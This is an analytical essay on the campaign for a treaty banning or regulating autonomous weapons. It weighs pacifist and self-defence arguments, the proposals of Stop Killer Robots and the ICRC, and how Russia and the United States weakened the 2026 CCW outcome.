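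Asking states for help raises a deeper difficulty. Wright and Achilleos-Sarll, in *Towards an abolitionist feminist peace*, recall Davis's question of how anyone can expect the state to solve violence against women when it keeps repeating its own history of colonialism, racism and war. WILPF asks those same states to write and enforce a treaty. Acheson, discussing the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, answers that law changes what people regard as normal. Cities have endorsed that treaty and some investors have left companies that make the weapons, even though no nuclear-armed state has joined. This is a reasonable case for using treaties, but it leaves abolitionists dependent on the present system for a long time.

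### Ukraine and the argument from self-defence

A country under invasion has to defend itself with the weapons it can get. In Ukraine, jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can find its own target may still complete the attack. According to Acheson's submission, AI-powered drones from the European company Helsing are already in use there. Fear of Russia has also affected other arms treaties. In March 2026 the Indian news site ThePrint reported that European states had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban over Russian threats.

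In the 2023 interview, Acheson called Russia's invasion of Ukraine illegal and distinguished self-determination from offensive war, but did not say what that distinction meant for arming Ukraine. Acheson mainly replied that activists had long opposed the system that led to the war, and that people now demanded a quick verdict for or against it. The abolition essay gives a similar answer to the general question of what to do about those who would harm us. It argues that police, prisons and nuclear bombs seem necessary only because the present order values violence and profits from it.

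This may explain well how wars start, but it is little help to a country already fighting one. Ukraine cannot end Russian militarism by giving up its own weapons. A pacifist can accept that outcome, and WILPF's opposition to all war is consistent. But a reader who thinks people may use force to repel an invader will need a different reason to deny them a useful weapon.

A treaty that bound both sides would give Ukraine a reason to give up autonomous weapons, because Russia can use them too, and Ukraine might be safer if neither country had them. But *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations in November 2026, so for now Ukraine would be giving up weapons that Russia intends to keep.

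Supporters also argue that machines can spare soldiers' lives. Acheson understands why this appeals to advanced militaries, but replies that it moves the risk onto everyone else. Even a non-pacifist can find this reply convincing for a war of choice, since a government that starts a war ought to suffer losses of its own. It is much less convincing for a conscript defending a town, whose death does nothing to restrain the government that attacked. The reply also implies, uncomfortably, that soldiers' deaths are useful as a check on their leaders. WILPF can avoid this implication by saying that nobody should send the soldiers at all, but that again assumes pacifism.

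Finally, if all weapons are wrong, it is not obvious why WILPF should campaign against this one. In the interview, Acheson gave a practical answer about nuclear weapons, saying that they are part of a larger problem but that the world could still eliminate them first, without promoting other weapons to replace them. The same answer would work for autonomous weapons, but it shows only that the campaign is consistent with WILPF's wider aims, not that it should come before work on artillery or rifles. In a November 2025 editorial, Acheson reported that most states at the UN were pleading for an end to wars fought with existing weapons.

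Geyer and Acheson's case for acting early was a reason to give autonomous weapons priority. That reason is weaker now that the ICRC describes the weapons as "already a reality", though a treaty could still limit their spread. Autonomous weapons differ from other weapons because a machine selects the people it attacks. Someone can object to that and still believe that countries need armies.

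## A binding treaty or voluntary rules

Governments can limit autonomous weapons without giving up their armies, but they disagree about how. Most favour a legally binding treaty. The United States and some other military powers prefer to rely on existing law and voluntary measures, such as political declarations, codes of conduct and shared good practice.

### The German forum of April 2020

Geyer and Acheson's report on the German online forum of 1–2 April 2020 records the main positions at an early stage. The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, Janis Karklins of Latvia, had asked states to describe how they applied the group's eleven guiding principles at home, hoping that comparing national practice would lead to an international framework.

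Amanda Wall of the US State Department welcomed this plan. Wall saw no gap in the law and wanted states to identify good practice for obeying it, developing the weapons and dividing work between people and machines. Wall also wanted states to agree on the substance before choosing between a treaty and a declaration, because "form must follow function". Karl Chang of the Defense Department opposed any new standard on human control. Chang presented three common military situations and suggested that the group discuss what existing law requires in each.

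The British officer David Walker also saw no gap, though he expected developers to keep reassessing how they review new weapons for legality. His other objection was that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions dealt with weapons that already had an established pattern of harm, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would be "applying prohibitions to a concept".

In an earlier session, Chile's delegate, Pamela Moraga, had argued that political declarations, codes of conduct and national weapon reviews were not enough. She also objected to Karklins's method of putting the principles into practice country by country, which she said would skew the debate towards the states developing the weapons. This is a good point, since a state without such weapons has little practice to share. Alessandro Candeas of Brazil also wanted a binding protocol, but accepted declarations, corporate codes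 and market restrictions as steps towards one. Chile and Brazil differed mainly over whether voluntary rules would lead to a treaty or replace one.

Governments can agree on voluntary rules more quickly than on a treaty, and the military powers are more likely to accept them, but a government can drop them just as quickly. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2017), Stop Killer Robots welcomed national pledges not to acquire the weapons but warned that "policy can expire, be overridden, and replaced". Governments can leave treaties too, as the European withdrawals from the landmine ban show, but they have to do so openly.

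In their closing paragraph, Geyer and Acheson answer only Walker, arguing that the weapons should be prohibited before they do harm. They do not address there the claim that existing law has no gap. The arguments against that claim in their report come from speakers they summarise, chiefly Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC and Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School.

### The treaty that Stop Killer Robots proposes

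Docherty used the forum to present a treaty outline written for the campaign with the help of law students. Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) covers every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data, but its restrictions apply more narrowly. In a companion set of questions and answers, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2020) gives the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. The treaty would cover Iron Dome because sensors find its targets, but would probably not restrict it, because it works within tight limits, fires at munitions and lets a person override it.

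The outline has three main obligations:

- **A general duty.** States would have to maintain meaningful human control over all use of force, by police as well as armies.
- **Prohibitions.** States could not develop, produce or use weapons that by their nature escape meaningful human control, for example because they are too complex for their users to understand. A second ban would cover weapons that target people, even under good human control.
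- **Duties for all other autonomous weapons.** Operators would have to understand how the weapon works before activating it. The treaty could also set minimum standards of reliability, or limit where and for how long a weapon may operate.

The campaign has become firmer about the ban on targeting people. The 2019 paper said that the treaty "could" include one, while Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* now demands it. A weapon that recognises tanks would fall outside this ban. The campaign can defend the distinction because it objects to sensors processing people as objects, but the tank's crew would still be killed by a machine's choice of target.

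Docherty says meaningful control requires more than switching a weapon on. The person responsible needs to understand the weapon and the surroundings, and to have time to think. The weapon should behave predictably, relay information and allow someone to intervene. Limits on time, area and type of target add to that control. None of these is enough alone, and the outline leaves the thresholds to negotiators. An army could therefore accept the whole outline and still argue that a six-hour search over ten square kilometres counts as meaningful control.

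The two-tier approach would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. WILPF's May 2025 statement sounds stricter. It calls for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and ensures human control over force, a moratorium on their development in the meantime, and no investment in the companies that design or build them.

Much of the difference comes from WILPF's narrower definition of autonomous weapons. It includes only weapons without meaningful human control, so WILPF's ban covers roughly the same weapons as the campaign's first prohibition. WILPF would probably not count Iron Dome as an autonomous weapon, whereas the campaign does count it as one and would allow it. The two demands are compatible as treaty proposals.

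Docherty and Acheson disagree about what the treaty is for. Docherty presents the duties of control partly as a way to let technology develop within limits, while Acheson wants no military AI at all. Docherty responds to the worry that regulation would weaken the ban by saying that the duties create no exceptions to it and cover only weapons it does not reach. That seems right, and without the duties those weapons would face no special rules.

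### Whether existing law is enough

The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Lawand told the German forum that these rules make an autonomous weapon unlawful if it is unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space. Wall and Walker had a point, because a treaty that banned only the most uncontrollable weapons would largely restate this law.

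Lawand nevertheless thought that the existing rules left questions unanswered and that states needed to agree on limits. Docherty argues that the drafters wrote those rules for humans and could not have foreseen full autonomy. A treaty would make their application clearer and more consistent, and would also cover development, production and policing.

Suppose an officer releases a weapon to search a district for military vehicles for six hours. The law requires precautions but does not specify whether the officer's judgment at the start is still good enough in the fifth hour, and two competent military lawyers could disagree. A treaty could settle this with a time limit. The common understandings that Chang wanted could too, perhaps sooner, but only for armies that chose to follow them.

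The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that would clearly add to the law. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the landmine ban's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

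The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Present law also allows attacks on a civilian object while the enemy is using it for military purposes. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service. An autonomous weapon might strike the bus after the soldiers have stopped using it. Defenders of existing law can rightly reply that such an attack is already unlawful and that each army must find its own way to avoid it, but this leaves the passengers dependent on the precautions of whichever army sent the weapon. The dispute about a "gap" is largely about whether states should trust armies to apply general rules or bind them to specific ones.

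### Banning a weapon before it causes harm

States can ban a weapon because of the harm they expect it to do, without the established pattern of harm that Walker demands. The CCW's own members did so in 1995, when they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, though no army had yet made regular use of them.

Autonomous weapons are harder to ban by treaty. A blinding laser has one purpose, which a treaty can describe in a sentence, and armies could give it up while keeping lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, and the military powers expect a great deal from it. The laser protocol also covers only use and transfer, but Stop Killer Robots and WILPF want to prohibit development too. States adopted the protocol by consensus, so no major power at the negotiations was determined to stop it.

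A ban on development raises a problem because civilian and military software overlap. Docherty would prohibit research only if the technology could serve no other purpose or if the developers explicitly intended it for prohibited weapons. This protects civilian robotics, but much of an autonomous drone's technology, such as navigation and object recognition, also has other uses. A developer could do most of the work lawfully and add the last piece of software later.

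Events have since weakened Walker's objection. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. News reports from November 2026 are more cautious. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites activists as saying that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few cases but not widely rolled out. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that humans remain in control for now, though very remotely. Even by these accounts, "concept" is no longer a fair description. But as armies start to rely on the weapons, they have something to lose from a ban, which makes the laser precedent less helpful.

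### The talks of 2026

By August 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts had a detailed draft of possible treaty elements. It prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, and it set out measures for human judgment, control and testing. It did not prohibit weapons that target people, although that ban would most directly address the dignity argument. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both objected to this omission but urged states to start negotiating from the text.

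The group adopted a weaker version on 5 September. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final text no longer referred to ethics, to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also referred only to the law of war instead of all international law, which matters for policing because human rights law governs the police.

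The report still affirmed that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgment. The United States, which had opposed a new standard on human control in 2020, could accept this without changing its position on the law, because the text presents control as a requirement of existing law. The agreement is nonetheless useful because it makes it harder to argue that a fully uncontrolled weapon could be lawful.

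Support for a treaty was much wider than the report suggested. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots had counted 130 countries that supported a binding instrument, some of which must be outside the convention. The campaign's later release, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, gives the number at the midpoint of the Review Conference in November. The drop from 130 to 98 probably reflects a different way of counting rather than a loss of support.

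Before the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations. NPR reports that Russia delayed the meeting on its first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of what followed. According to his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key passages were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. During Friday night the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, under the text, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and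 restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions.

These talks took place behind closed doors, so some of the detail depends on what delegates told Løvold. But ABC News and NPR both report that on 21 November states agreed to two more years of work without deciding whether the result would be legally binding.

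Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That slightly overstates their success, because the Americans had asked for five years and for guidelines that were certain to be optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Still, the instrument needs consensus, so either country can stop it from becoming a treaty.

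That year's negotiations also tested Wall's advice to settle the substance first. States had spent years on substance and adopted a set of elements in September, but in November they still could not agree on the form. Wall could answer that the September text was thin because states disagreed on substance. But if the same governments can keep the text thin and then cite that as a reason to wait, Wall's advice gives states no way to reach a decision.

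### Leaving the convention

The campaign has threatened for years to take the issue outside the CCW. In a June 2019 statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019), it warned CCW members that if they did not negotiate, willing states would "move down another path". Common Dreams (2022) reported a renewed call from Human Rights Watch that included alternative strategies, after nearly a decade of talks. Treaty supporters still returned to the CCW in 2026, presumably because the military powers were there.

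One route to a treaty would start with Article 8 of the convention. As Stop Killer Robots explains it, any state or group of states can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference open to every country must follow. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted would be enough if nearly all of them agreed, as their earlier statements suggest they would. Stop Killer Robots does not explain in its briefing how the conference would adopt a treaty. If it required consensus, a single state could still block the treaty.

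States could also negotiate independently, as they did for the landmine ban, and set their own voting rules. Løvold now favours leaving the CCW. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out. Docherty expects a treaty to influence them anyway, because clear prohibitions create a stigma against a weapon. The landmine ban offers some support for this, since it made landmines disreputable even though the United States, Russia and China did not join.

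Stigma may work less well against autonomous weapons because violations are harder to see. A mine in a field is evidence that somebody laid it, but the wreckage of a drone may not reveal whether a person approved its target. At the German forum, Anja Dahlmann, a researcher on the regulation of autonomous weapons, raised the related problem that a state could change a weapon's software after inspectors had checked it. A government outside the treaty could deny that its weapons acted alone, and a government inside it could secretly violate it.

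A treaty without the major military powers could do more to limit the spread of these weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told NPR that armed groups, criminals and individuals can easily buy or even build some of them. Docherty's outline would require members to pass national laws with criminal penalties, which could restrict makers and buyers in every country that joined. That would be a substantial benefit even if no major power signed. But the treaty would not protect people from the weapons of countries that stayed out, which is why supporters have spent so long trying to keep those countries in the talks.

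After November 2026 that reason for waiting is weaker. States can negotiate a treaty elsewhere while taking part in the CCW's work until 2028, so they can begin without giving up their access to the military powers. The parallel talks might put pressure on the CCW, although Russia and the United States could just as well use them as a reason to stop cooperating there.
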